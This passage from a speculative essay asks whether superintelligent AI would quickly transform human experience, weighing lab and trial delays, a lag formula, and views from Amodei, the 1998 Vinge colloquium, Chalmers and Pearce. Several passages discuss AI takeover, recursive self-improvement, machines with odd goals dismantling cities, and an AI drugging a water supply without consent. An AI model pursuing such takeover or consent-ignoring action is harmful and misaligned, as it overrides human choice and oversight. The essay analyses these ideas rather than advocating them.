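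The most informative evidence on what happens to such ideas afterwards comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The researchers combined about 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They sorted all three by scientific task to compare them. The scientists surveyed said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of this time back into research.

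But 44 per cent said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41 per cent said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that 89 per cent of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of it checking the AI's output, and 46 per cent spent more than a quarter. Hall notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

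Seven hours out of a forty-hour week would be a speed-up of about 1.2, if the saved time were as productive as the rest. That is far below Amodei's ten, but these scientists were using the tools of 2026, so the figure is weak evidence of what a far superior machine could do. The backlog is more relevant, since it suggests that thinking has sped up and testing has not kept pace. A longer list of hypotheses can still help if it allows a laboratory to choose better ones and so run fewer rounds of experiments. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the team did not measure the quality of the hypotheses. About half of the scientists also said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, which may make them less likely to attempt something as risky as creating a new form of human experience.

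Some fields have no such backlog because they can test ideas on a computer. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, gives the example of the degree–diameter problem, which is to find the largest network in which each point has a limited number of links and any two points are within a limited number of steps. A program can check a proposed network at once, which is not possible for a proposed drug for grief. A public table lists the largest known network for 126 versions of the problem. Between January and 7 October 2026, contributors replaced records 192 times, across 80 versions. DeBardeleben cautions that the table's history is incomplete and that the timing does not establish AI as the cause.

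DeBardeleben accepts, up to a point, that superior machines would also make testing easier, since designing and interpreting a test require reasoning. A machine can learn more from each measurement, but only once that measurement has been made.

Experiments on brains are slow largely because neurons take time to grow, animals take time to learn, and a treatment meant to last a year takes a year to observe. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds automated virtual laboratories, told Hall that laboratories can so far automate mainly some chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Better robots would help with handling the animals, but they would not make neurons grow or animals learn any faster.

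Anthropic has tried to estimate how much this physical work matters. For *How scientists use Claude* (2026), its economists analysed 207,049 research sessions with its AI model, Claude, and surveyed 528 scientists. According to a news report, Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), if AI did every non-physical part of research on the same budget, output would rise 15 to 16 times in fields such as computing and mathematics, but only three to four times in laboratory sciences such as biology and chemistry, where physical tasks take about 40 per cent of researchers' time. A simpler calculation gives a figure of the same order for the laboratory sciences. If physical work takes 40 per cent of a project's time and the rest takes no time, the project finishes 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as fast.

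These are modelled results, and they assume that people still do the physical work. They also concern output rather than speed. A laboratory that runs four studies at once instead of one has quadrupled its output, but each study may take as long as before. The lag between the singularities depends on how long it takes to complete one particular series of studies, each of which needs the results of the one before.

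New kinds of experience are also hard to study because the most important evidence comes from people who have had them. A mouse's behavior can show that a drug makes it less fearful or that it will work to get more, but a mouse cannot describe a feeling that no mouse or person has had before. A superior machine might learn to predict people's reports from brain activity, but it would need many reports to learn from.

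### Drugs, devices and human trials

The next step, making the drug or device, is partly design and partly manufacture, and design is already getting much faster. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, from August 2026, reports that Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 target molecules. At least some designs worked for 14 of the targets, and between 22 and 35 per cent of all designs worked. This early stage of drug development has usually taken a specialist weeks or months for each target. Binding is only a start, especially for a drug meant to act on the mind, because most proteins in the blood never enter the brain. An implant also requires factories, materials that last for decades inside living tissue, and surgeons or surgical robots.

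Human trials are the step that people most often name as a limit. Amodei thinks much of their slowness comes from the weakness of the drugs, and the statistics support him. By a common rule of thumb, a trial that compares two groups needs about

n = 16/d²

people in each, where d is the average effect of the treatment divided by the typical spread between people. A weak drug with d = 0.2 requires 400 people per group, while a strong one with d = 0.8 requires 25. A machine that found very effective treatments would therefore make trials smaller, cheaper and easier to fill. AI could also help to find the volunteers. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that software which matches patients' records to trials may ease the shortage of recruits.

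Strong effects do less to speed up the search for harm. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that strikes one person in 10,000, a trial needs about 30,000 people, however well the treatment works. Researchers also can't detect a harm within a month if it takes five years to appear, no matter how many volunteers they recruit. Amodei similarly says in a footnote that scientists might double the human lifespan within his five to ten years without yet knowing it.

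His example of a fast trial is the mRNA vaccine against COVID, which regulators approved in nine months. He thinks they should arguably have approved it in about two. For his forecast, he thinks it would be fast enough if a new drug took a year in total and many drugs were in trials at once. But the vaccine protected people from a virus that was killing thousands a day. A healthy person who wants a richer inner life can safely wait, and a regulator has less reason to accept unknown risks on that person's behalf. If the treatment permanently altered emotion or memory, five or ten years of follow-up would not seem excessive.

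### Approval

A superior machine could write an application for approval in minutes, answer every technical question about it, and advise the regulator, who might then decide within days. But it could not supply the authority for the decision. DeBardeleben argues that such authority must come from an institution people can hold responsible, and that present AI systems cannot be accountable in that sense.

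Laws can change, and Amodei suggests that AI could help improve the trial system or create jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. A treatment might also reach healthy people indirectly, if regulators approved it for severe depression and doctors then prescribed it for other purposes, as they could in many countries. Regulators have approved contraceptives for healthy people for decades, so they need not reject a treatment just because it cures no disease. Amodei also observes that people generally use new medicines once they exist, whereas regulation and misplaced fear have held back technologies such as nuclear power. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his 2026 sequel, he is less confident about institutions in general and calls it "deeply unclear" whether society is mature enough for the power that AI will bring.

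### A formula for the lag

A simple model shows how these steps combine. Suppose that on the day a superior intelligence arrives, people would still need F + W years to reach a subjective singularity without its help. W is the part that faster thinking can shorten, such as reading, design and analysis. F is the part that it cannot, such as waiting for cells to grow, for side effects to appear and for people to decide. If the machine does the first part k times faster, that part takes W/k years, and the lag is

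L = F + W/k

Since W/k can never be negative, L can never fall below F. The table gives the lag in years when W is 50.

| Years that cannot be hurried (F) | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.5 | 5.05 |
| 20 | 25 | 20.5 | 20.05 |

In every row, the first tenfold speed-up saves 45 years. Increasing the speed-up from 10 to 100 times saves another four and a half years, and increasing it from 100 to 1,000 times saves about five months more. The total speed-up is (F + W)/(F + W/k), which always stays below 1 + W/F. With F at 5 and W at 50, the machine can bring the subjective singularity forward by a factor of less than 11, even if it thinks a billion times faster than people.

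Amodei's estimates imply a delay of this kind, though he uses no formula. He is open to the idea that AI could achieve 1,000 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical that it could achieve 100 years of progress in one. Without a fixed delay, these would be much the same claim, because a machine that did 1,000 years of work in ten years would do 100 in one. But if the delay F is 4 years and the speedup k is 500, 100 years of work take 4.2 years and 1,000 take 6. Amodei also describes such a delay in words, writing that experiments have a certain "latency" and that scientists must repeat them an "irreducible" number of times.

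F is the total time taken by the steps that must happen one after another. If a trial takes three years, approval one and public acceptance five, F is nine years, and a machine that made approval instant would only reduce it to eight. When steps can happen at the same time, only the longest counts. F also depends on how minds are changed. Amodei expects embryo screening to prevent much mental illness, and parents might one day use it to choose a child's temperament. But a child born the year after the machine arrives will not be an adult for nearly two decades, so F for that method is close to 20 years.

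The model's main weakness is that it treats F as a fixed number. A sufficiently inventive machine might find a way to speed up a step that nobody can currently hurry.

### Whether smarter machines could get round the delays

Readers on LessWrong, a web forum with frequent debates about the future of AI, made this objection soon after Amodei published the essay. In the discussion *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter complained that Amodei seemed to picture a million systems slightly smarter than the best humans for the whole five to ten years, even though such systems could build better ones and greatly expand the supply of energy and computers. A second added that this would mean many times more intellectual labour than civilisation has ever spent on any topic, and did not see how anybody could be confident that so much work would fail to get round the bottlenecks. Another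 thought that molecular-scale machinery would remove the limits on experiments, and that even humanlike robots could make experiments at least ten times faster.

Amodei anticipated part of this in a footnote. He thinks AI will probably be used to create more powerful AI, but that the effect will be smaller than one might imagine because intelligence has diminishing marginal returns. He borrows the idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from extra pilots. When intelligence is plentiful, other factors limit progress, and he lists the speed of the outside world, missing data, the unpredictability of complex systems, human constraints and the laws of physics. But he also expects AI to get around many of these limits in time, so he and his critics disagree mainly about how soon this will happen.

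The objection makes two claims about the formula. The first is that k could be far greater than ten, but the table shows that this would make little difference once F is the larger term. The second is that F itself could shrink. Here the critics have a good point, because Amodei doesn't prove that any particular delay is irreducible, and the history of science includes many shortcuts that nobody foresaw. But F falls near zero only if every slow step in the sequence has a shortcut. For example, robots that run experiments ten times faster would not shorten the wait for a regulator who wants five years of safety data.

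The most direct shortcut would be to replace trials with prediction. If a machine could simulate a brain well enough to predict a drug's effects over ten years, volunteers would only have to confirm the result. Scientists might also find early signs of later harm, much as doctors use blood pressure to estimate the risk of a stroke. Researchers would first have to validate either method, and the obvious way to check a ten-year prediction is to wait ten years. They could shorten the wait by testing the method on drugs that people have already taken for decades, though this would be less convincing for a treatment unlike any of them.

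Emulated people would make much faster subjects. An emulation that ran a thousand times faster than a brain would live through ten years in under four days, and could report how it felt. F might therefore become very small for uploads once uploading worked. This speed cannot explain how the first uploads would come about soon after machine intelligence, since nobody has yet faithfully emulated even a worm.

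F would also be smaller if people had started early. A trial that began four years before the superior machine arrived would have four fewer years left to run. If neuroscientists already had a powerful, well-tested treatment that needed one last improvement, the machine might supply it in a week. In that case, though, human research would deserve much of the credit, and the short lag would depend on lucky timing.

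Finally, people could skip the precautions. If a treatment worked within an hour and wore off within a day, many would be tempted to try it before any trial, and they could share recipes faster than any agency could act. Some would also accept the greater risk of a lasting change. The first radically altered minds could then appear within weeks of the machine's arrival, though a few thousand enthusiasts would not make up a moderately large percentage of humanity.

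### Who offers the change, and who accepts it

This happens only if the machines, or whoever directs them, choose to offer the change. A company might prefer to use its machines to design chips or trade shares, and a government might fear what altered citizens would do. Amodei thinks the pace of change in his essay is close to the limit of what society can absorb without extreme turbulence. Someone who controlled the machines and shared that view might hold back a treatment that was ready.

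Machines with good values might also be slower than machines without them. Amodei writes that an aligned AI, meaning one whose goals fit human interests, would not want to break laws or harm people to get results. Such a system would wait for safety trials and let people refuse. One that ignored consent could put a drug in the water supply without waiting for approval or choice, so the shortest lag may occur in a future that hardly anybody would choose.

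People must also accept what they are offered, and better evidence would not persuade everyone. In a LessWrong discussion of *The personal implications of AGI realism*, one commenter dismissed uploading as a route to a longer life because "your copy is not you". Someone who believes that will refuse destructive uploading even if every test shows that the copy is perfect. Others may refuse to alter their emotions for religious reasons, or because they like who they are. A far superior machine might be able to persuade most of them, but persuasion that nobody could resist would be hard to distinguish from compulsion.

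Even when people are willing, delivering the treatment takes time. Suppose a subjective singularity requires a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, and the treatment is an implant. Ten thousand surgical robots, each doing ten operations a day, would need about 22 years. A million robots would need only 80 days, but they would first have to be built and supplied with clinics, power and nurses. A pill would avoid the queue for surgery, but many people would want to see how it affected their friends over a few years before taking it themselves, and a superior machine would not make those years pass faster.

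## When machine intelligence surpasses people and leaves their experience unchanged

A machine far more intelligent than people could exist for centuries without anyone using it to alter a human brain. It might take no interest in people, or its owners might want it only for other work. The technological singularity would then have happened without a subjective one, as it does in Lem's story about Honest Annie. In 1998 several writers argued that a real superintelligence might also leave most lives largely unchanged.

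### Benford, Nielsen and More on Vinge's singularity

Their comments come from an online colloquium that Robin Hanson organised. According to his *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and for two weeks in September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians list, a transhumanist email list.

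Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, thought most of humanity would take no part in a singularity, because any singularity "can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". In mathematics, a quantity that grows according to dx/dt = x² becomes infinite in a finite time, but with some resistance added, so that dx/dt = x² − cx³, it levels off at 1/c. Benford's resistance consisted of glitches and failures of power or support. If a few people did pass beyond the view of the rest, he expected that most of humanity would barely notice. Those few would still need the necessities of life and protection from people who envied them, and they could exercise physical power only by dealing with everyone else.

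The equation also shows that resistance makes growth finite but not necessarily modest. If c is one millionth, x levels off at a million. Vinge agreed that nothing in his version of the singularity becomes infinite.

The physicist Michael Nielsen, another contributor, replied on the mailing list that he found Benford's main point questionable. In *Singularity: remarks on Benford's comments* (Nielsen, 1998), he asked what would stop a superintelligence from getting round every obstacle, or the rest of humanity from following once an interruption was over. But he took from Benford the useful idea that an individual and a large group may need quite different amounts of time to pass through a singularity, and that each case requires its own argument. Benford's travellers seem to be people, so he was describing radically altered minds, but too few of them to make a subjective singularity.

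His argument applies less well to machines. They too would need power and repairs, but Vinge replied that superhuman beings would soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on the people who stayed behind. If so, people would lose their bargaining power, but the machines would also lose a reason to deal with them and might leave them alone more than machines that needed their help would.

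In his own comment, Nielsen assumed that people would build machines more intelligent than themselves within a few decades, and asked whether those machines would take over. He called an AI "dominant" if it seized control of every area in which people care about being in charge. He thought it far from certain that a superintelligence would do this, and gave the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. In the alternative, "Limited AI", the machines occupy some niche that people have never seriously occupied, and have little reason to compete with people for resources. People and bacteria share the Earth in this way, and each has a claim to be the dominant species. Under Limited AI, parts of human life would go on much as before.

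Vinge liked the comparison. He added that people might mistake such an intelligence for a force of nature, or that superintelligences might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star, where data can move faster. But he warned that "second and third rate superhumans" might be stuck where people live.

The comparison with bacteria is less reassuring than it seems, because people kill bacteria in enormous numbers with antibiotics, boiling water and bleach, despite having no wish to live as bacteria do. A machine could likewise harm people without wanting anything they have. Nielsen also suggested that people might harness a Limited AI, as they have harnessed the *Penicillium* mould. Some would then surely use it for neuroscience. Limited AI therefore leaves human experience unchanged only while people cannot use it for brain research, or choose not to.

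Max More doubted two assumptions he attributed to Vinge: that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically from human-level AI, and, especially, that everything would then change within weeks at most. He argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace. Even a few superintelligences would not speed up the economy very much. But More allowed that physical change could be fast if robotics and full-blown nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule, had arrived first.

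More's argument supports a long delay between the technological and subjective singularities, but not a lasting separation. He thought superintelligence would most likely come from closer integration of people with machines, and expected billions of augmented humans to matter more than any single superior intellect. People's minds may therefore change throughout the process. Slow institutions would make the technological singularity less sudden and might give people time to keep up with it.

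### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another contributor to the colloquium, answered the others at length in *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998). He called More's doubt about the first assumption, the jump from human-level AI to superintelligence, the best objection anyone had raised. He replied that a machine with every human ability would already be well beyond human level, because it could combine those abilities with fast, exact computation. As an example, he imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov joined to the chess computer Deep Blue, a player that could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and examine a million moves in a fraction of a second.

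Such a machine could also rewrite its own program. Yudkowsky's account of what happens next is qualitative, but a simple series captures it. Suppose an improvement of size d allows the machine to find another of size rd, then one of size r²d, and so on. If r is below 1, the total gain is

d + rd + r²d + … = d/(1 − r)

The machine gains a total of 2d before stalling if r = 0.5, and 10d if r = 0.9. If r is 1 or more, its total gain grows without limit. Yudkowsky guessed that a machine would stall below human level until it understood its own architecture, and would then quickly surpass people. He admitted that More could be right, because all humans have roughly the same intelligence, which might mean that any mind tends to stall at that level. But people cannot redesign their own brains, so he thought their plateau was weak evidence about a machine that could redesign itself.

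Hanson, in *Re: Human AI to superhuman (Re: Max More)* (1998), found this unconvincing. He wrote that people have been improving themselves for a hundred thousand years and always make the easy improvements first. Big easy gains are rare, most growth comes from many small ones, and the whole world economy improves together rather than one creature improving itself. If he is right, superintelligence is unlikely to begin with an isolated machine like Honest Annie. Superior machines would develop inside an economy full of people, and would change how those people live long before anyone called the machines superintelligent.

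Yudkowsky came closest to answering More's point about institutions in a later post addressed to Hanson, *Re: Human AI to superhuman* (Yudkowsky, 1998). He expected a machine somewhat smarter than people to solve the remaining problems of molecular engineering, then use existing laboratory equipment, such as a protein synthesiser, to make a device that could copy itself. After that, he thought, it could build anything without waiting for a company to restructure or a bank to lend. More had already granted that nanotechnology would remove much of the delay, provided it came before the superintelligence. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a superintelligence could develop it quickly by itself. Yudkowsky wrote that he took the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler's word for what such devices could do.

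Yudkowsky replied to Nielsen with a list of "zone barriers", reasons why superintelligences might not interact with people or might keep the world as it is. He rated two moderately probable. Superintelligences might find a way out of our universe and leave at once, perhaps leaving a few artefacts behind, or they might conclude that no goal has any value and stop acting. In either case, there would be a technological singularity without a subjective one. He gave a low probability to a pact among superintelligences everywhere to reserve a tiny share of their capacity for the species that created them.

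Limited AI resembles another item on the list, in which superintelligences stay on Earth without competing with people. Yudkowsky thought they would either care about people and remake the world accordingly, or not care and ignore them. Apart from something like the pact, he could see no arrangement in which they helped a little and otherwise left human life as it was. This is a good objection to the version of Limited AI in which people harness the machines and nothing important changes. It does not apply to the version in which the machines are indifferent to people. Yudkowsky accepted that such indifference would have much the same effect as the machines leaving.

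He attributed some of these ratings to a theory of motivation he has since abandoned. In 1998 he thought a sufficiently intelligent machine would probably discard any arbitrary goals its makers gave it and act on whatever is objectively worthwhile. He therefore rated it only "very slightly plausible" that superintelligences would keep odd goals from their programmers. Without the theory, that possibility becomes much more important. A machine with an odd goal might ignore people for ever if the goal took it elsewhere, or it might take apart their cities for materials.

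Yudkowsky also considered people whom the singularity preserves exactly as they are, and said they would not be part of it. He doubted that they could accept even a little enhancement and remain recognisable. He argued that greater intelligence would wear away hope and fear, because a mind that knew the probability of every event would have no use for them, and that once the fear of change had gone, nothing would stop the person from redesigning everything else. He asked what pain would be to someone who knew exactly how long it would last and what to do about it. It would still hurt, just as forty seconds of dental drilling is unpleasant even when the patient knows how long it will take. Intelligence may change what people fear without removing fear itself, so modest enhancement need not lead to a new kind of mind.

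A more serious difficulty for all these scenarios is that there may be many superior machines. If one leaves the universe, its engineers can build another. People stay unaltered only if every machine and every machine's owner leaves them alone. If each of 100 machines independently has a 99 per cent chance of never altering people on a large scale, the chance that none of them ever does is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. With 500 machines, it is below 1 per cent. Real machines would not be independent, since many would be copies of one another with the same goals, and one machine might prevent the rest from interfering. But a lasting separation needs either a cause that affects all superintelligences alike, such as an irresistible reason to leave, or somebody able to enforce it.

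### Chalmers's four outcomes

In his 2010 analysis of the singularity, David Chalmers divided the possible outcomes for people in a world of superior machines into four kinds. He was mainly concerned with which of them people should want, but the categories also separate outcomes that change human experience from those that do not.

| Outcome | What happens to people | What happens to their experience |
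|---|---|---|
| Extinction | They die out | It ends |
| Isolation | They live on with little or no contact with the machines | It stays the same, unless they isolate themselves by uploading and then alter their minds |
| Inferiority | They share a world with machines that far surpass them | Circumstances change greatly, but minds need not |
| Integration | They become superintelligent themselves, through enhanced brains or enhanced uploads | It probably changes radically |

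Only integration comes close to guaranteeing a subjective singularity, and only if many people take part. Chalmers preferred it because he saw isolation as a kind of cultural and technological withdrawal and thought inferiority could make human lives much less significant. These reasons to hope for integration make it more likely only if people get to choose and enough of them share his preferences.

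Machines and people could be isolated from each other if either or both lived in a virtual world of their own. People might enter theirs by uploading, which is one of the two means that define a subjective singularity. But on Chalmers's view of consciousness, an exact upload would have the same experience as the original brain, so a town of uploads who kept their old minds and went on living as before would not have had a subjective singularity.

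Chalmers suspected that inferiority might be unworkable because the machines would run so much faster than people, but a difference in speed does not obviously prevent coexistence. People have long lived alongside trees, which live far more slowly, though only where people have let the trees stand. Chalmers also thought inferiority might be more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above everything else. But such machines would have a strong motive to alter human minds. A house by the sea makes most people happier for a year or two, whereas a suitable implant might do so permanently. People could then undergo a subjective singularity while remaining as far below the machines in intelligence as before. Machines that value human happiness may therefore be less likely than indifferent ones to leave human experience unchanged.

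If machines killed everyone before people had altered their minds on a large scale, the technological singularity would have happened without the subjective one, and the claim that the two must coincide would, strictly speaking, be false. But it would be odd to say that extinction leaves human experience unchanged. Extinction isn't a subjective singularity under the definition used here, which requires people to exist afterwards with altered or uploaded minds, though it might seem to fit Goertzel's phrase, "a replacement of human mind with something different", since minds of another kind would have replaced human ones. Forecasters who give the chance of "a technological singularity alone" should say how much of that chance is extinction, because two of them could agree on 40 per cent while one expects people to live as they do now and the other expects no one to survive.

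### Famous theorems and ordinary life in 2026

AI now surpasses people at some of the hardest intellectual work, so 2026 offers a partial test of whether this changes human experience. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, says that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. The same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's from September to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

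MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organisations of Lean specialists endorsed the Riemann proof the next day. Alpöge, who guided the search, credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But no person can yet follow the whole proof. According to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026), Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". People know that the hypothesis is true without knowing why, a small instance of what Goertzel had in mind when he compared people faced with superior machines to a dog watching its owner.

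Romero writes that the proof changes everything. It has changed mathematics as a career. Other evidence gives some idea of how far AI has reached into the lives of people who aren't mathematicians.

OpenAI said in September that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet said in October that more than a billion people a month used Google's Gemini app. The two figures overlap and cover different periods, so they cannot be added. Both count people who opened a program for any purpose. OpenAI's figure alone is about one person in seven, which might well be the "moderately large percentage of humans" that Goertzel's definition requires. It shows how fast software can spread when it needs no surgery, but not that the software changed users' brains in ways that reading, talking or learning do not.

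Both figures therefore measure changes in people's circumstances at most. Even much larger figures would not show a subjective singularity, because that requires neuromodification or uploading, and a count of users measures neither. The useful figure would be the number of people who had gained a kind of experience outside the ordinary human range from a drug, an implant or a change to their genes.

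How much we can conclude from the comparison depends on whether the technological singularity has happened yet. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers distinguishes AI at human level, AI+ above it, and AI++, which is as far beyond the smartest people as people are beyond a mouse. The systems of 2026 are past human level in parts of mathematics, but Alpöge still guided Claude's search for a proof, and a mouse could not do that for a person. If "far superior" means AI++, present systems fall short, and people who believe the two singularities must coincide would expect human experience to still be ordinary. The evidence does count against the cruder belief that superhuman results in any important field would soon transform human experience too.

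Mathematics is also the field where the gap between machine ability and human experience should be widest. A computer can check a proof in days without changing anyone's brain, while a treatment for the brain has to go through slow experiments and trials. The Riemann proof was also only two weeks old by early December. A better test would be a machine that surpassed neuroscientists as clearly as Claude surpasses most mathematicians, and then twenty or thirty years in which people could use its discoveries on themselves. If most of them still thought and felt as people do now, that would be much stronger evidence than anything available in 2026 that a technological singularity can happen without a subjective one.

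## When human experience changes without superior machines

People could also transform their experience before anyone builds a far superior machine, or even if no one ever does. In Goertzel's extreme case, people can feel bliss on command, but physics rules out much greater minds. The most developed proposal comes from David Pearce, a British philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering.

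### Pearce's biointelligence explosion

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) expects parents to move from choosing among embryos to editing genes, and eventually to designing whole genomes. Most parents would like a cheerful, clever child, so average mood and intelligence would both rise, and each generation would grow up better able to edit the next. But each round of improvement takes a generation, so ten rounds would take 250 years at 25 years a generation. Pearce thinks the gains would take hundreds and perhaps thousands of years, and he says that this would be "not a BioSingularity".

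Adults who edited their own genes could go faster. Pearce imagines "biohackers" who start with single genes later this century and work up to hundreds, using whatever intelligence they gain to design the next edits. In his account, these edits can build on one another because they last, unlike the effects of drugs, which soon wear off. Software would simulate each change beforehand, and only a few of the people involved would need to understand the genome.

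Mood comes first in this programme. People tend to return to a roughly constant level of happiness after good or bad events, a tendency psychologists call the hedonic treadmill. Pearce thinks natural selection favoured it because discontented ancestors left more descendants. He would keep the ups and downs but raise the level, or "set-point", so far that the lowest moments would feel better than the best moments do now.

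In *An Organic Singularity*, a set of slides, Pearce places new kinds of consciousness after terror has become physiologically impossible, because exploring strange states of mind is dangerous while a person can still have a "bad trip" and much safer afterwards. He believes most possible kinds of experience have never existed, because evolution moves by small steps and rarely keeps one that harms the animal. An engineer can make a large change all at once, even if a halfway stage would have been fatal. Pearce expects some of the new experiences to differ from anything people know as much as sight differs from hearing.

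This would clearly be a subjective singularity if enough people took part, but it is doubtful that it would happen quickly. Pearce accepts that proper trials would take decades and that most ethics committees would refuse them, so he expects biohackers to go ahead without trials. Even then, people would have to live with an edit for a while before knowing whether it was a good one. If that takes three years, twenty rounds of editing would take sixty. An edit that slightly damaged someone's judgement would also make the damage harder for them to notice. By contrast, an AI developer can test a new version in a day and delete it if it fails.

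It is also unclear how far the plan could succeed without superior machines. Pearce relies on "narrow" AI (programs good at particular tasks) and perhaps on quantum computers. In *Superintelligence, Superlongevity, and Superhappiness* (July 2026), he wrote that one might expect his programme to take centuries or millennia, but that recent AI could bring it within reach "later this century and beyond". He remains pessimistic about the timing. The more capable the AI his plan requires, the less likely human experience is to change before superior machines arrive.

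Raising the hedonic set-point probably needs less help from superior machines than inventing new kinds of consciousness. Pearce takes the few extraordinarily cheerful people who already exist as a genetic model for everyone else. Geneticists would look for variants that some healthy people already carry, but they would have no one to study for a kind of experience that nobody has ever had.

### Co-evolution, merger and replacement

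Pearce presents his view as an alternative to two better-known ones. In "fusion", which he associates with Kurzweil, people add implants to their brains and eventually upload their minds. In "replacement", self-improving software surpasses biological people and probably wipes them out. Pearce instead predicts "co-evolution", in which people rewrite their genes with the help of ever better software, and the superior intelligences are their biological descendants.

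Pearce does not object to brain implants, since the descendants he envisions would have them. But he rejects the idea that a mind could leave the brain, because he believes digital computers cannot be conscious. He bases this on the binding problem. When somebody watches a red ball roll past, different groups of neurons respond to its colour, shape and motion, yet the person sees one ball. Pearce argues that separate cells exchanging signals could no more produce a single experience than the population of China could become a single mind. He suggests that brains produce one through quantum coherence, a state in which many particles behave as one system.

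Pearce acknowledges that few researchers agree with him. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated that such coherence in a warm brain would break down within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, which seems far too short to be useful. Pearce replies that experience might consist of an extremely rapid succession of these states, and proposes looking for them with future instruments. Until somebody finds them, his case against conscious machines depends mostly on the lack of any other explanation for binding. This is a real gap in neuroscience, but it gives little support to his particular explanation.

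Pearce also doubts that unconscious machines could be superintelligent. His "full-spectrum superintelligence" has six components: unified perception, a self, an understanding of other minds, a sense of what matters, the ability to reason about many states of consciousness, and the pattern-matching and mathematical ability that IQ tests measure. Only the last clearly benefits from faster computers.

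Defining superintelligence to include knowing unfamiliar states of consciousness from the inside settles much of the argument in advance, because it excludes any intelligence without an extraordinary inner life. But a machine that felt nothing and still outdid every scientist, general and investor would change the world just as much, whether or not it was called a superintelligence. AI's recent successes in mathematics belong to Pearce's sixth component, so they do not contradict him, but they show how far a system can get with that component, whether or not it has the others.

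### The "organic singularity"

A year after Pearce's essay, the geneticist Alexei Sharov and the theoretical biologist Richard Gordon suggested in *Life Before Earth* (2013) that an "organic singularity" might come before the technological one. Most of their paper is about the distant past. They estimate that the functional part of the genome has doubled in length about every 376 million years, and infer that life began before the Earth formed. Near the end, they suggest that biologists might give a brain more neurons and denser connections by altering genes, or by using hormones and growth factors while it develops.

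This organic singularity would be an increase in intelligence, which need not bring a subjective singularity. A child with more neurons might grow up to be a better engineer and still feel hunger, pride and boredom as other people do. Some of Sharov and Gordon's other suggestions come closer to a subjective singularity. They discuss brain implants that would add a second field of vision showing a computer screen, and think such technology might eventually let people share memories directly. Somebody who remembered another person's childhood from that person's point of view would have an experience nobody has had before.

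Their reasons for doubting the technological singularity have held up poorly. They expected progress in computing to be less revolutionary than in the previous three decades. They also argued that forecasters should consider civilisation as a whole, whose complexity doubles roughly every twenty years, rather than a few technologies that double every year or so. Machines have since overtaken people at some of the hardest intellectual work, however quickly civilisation as a whole has developed.

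Adults with enlarged brains would also be slow to arrive, because the treatment has to happen while the brain is developing, in fetuses or small children. If the first treated children were born in 2027, they would turn eighteen in 2045, the year Kurzweil gives for his singularity. Sharov and Gordon do not say how much smarter such children would be.

### Why feeling and intelligence can change separately

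Pearce's programme depends on the claim that people can raise their set-point and keep their wits. He argues that intelligent behaviour requires a mind to respond to differences between better and worse, and does not require any particular level of happiness. A simple equation makes the point. Let a person's mood be

m = b + s·x

where b is the set-point, x is how well things are going, and s is how strongly mood responds to events. If the person compares two options, A and B, the difference in mood between them is

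m(A) − m(B) = s·(x(A) − x(B))

The set-point b cancels out, so raising it improves every moment of life without changing any choice. But setting s to zero gives constant bliss in which no option feels better than any other. Pearce agrees that uniform bliss would be incompatible with acting intelligently.

The equation is too simple, because mood also affects attention, memory and the willingness to take risks. People in a manic state often feel wonderful but make bad decisions, such as spending their savings. But many very cheerful people run businesses and raise children well, so a moderate rise in b is compatible with good judgement. Nobody knows whether that holds at the levels Pearce has in mind.

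People can differ in what they feel without differing in intelligence. Some people inherit two faulty copies of the gene SCN9A and never feel pain. They injure themselves often, especially as children, but they can think as well as anyone else. Conversely, a tax lawyer with an implant that recalled every published ruling might outperform all her colleagues yet feel much as she did before.

The two can nevertheless be linked in the brain. In 1999 Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra copies of the gene for NR2B, a receptor subunit, and the mice learned faster. Later work found that they were also more sensitive to pain. Pearce mentions these mice and suggests that a person who made the same change could also insert a pain-reducing variant of SCN9A. But each repair may have its own side effects, and edits might also interact. Ten edits give 45 possible pairs, and 300 give 44,850. Pearce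 expects powerful software to keep track of these interactions.

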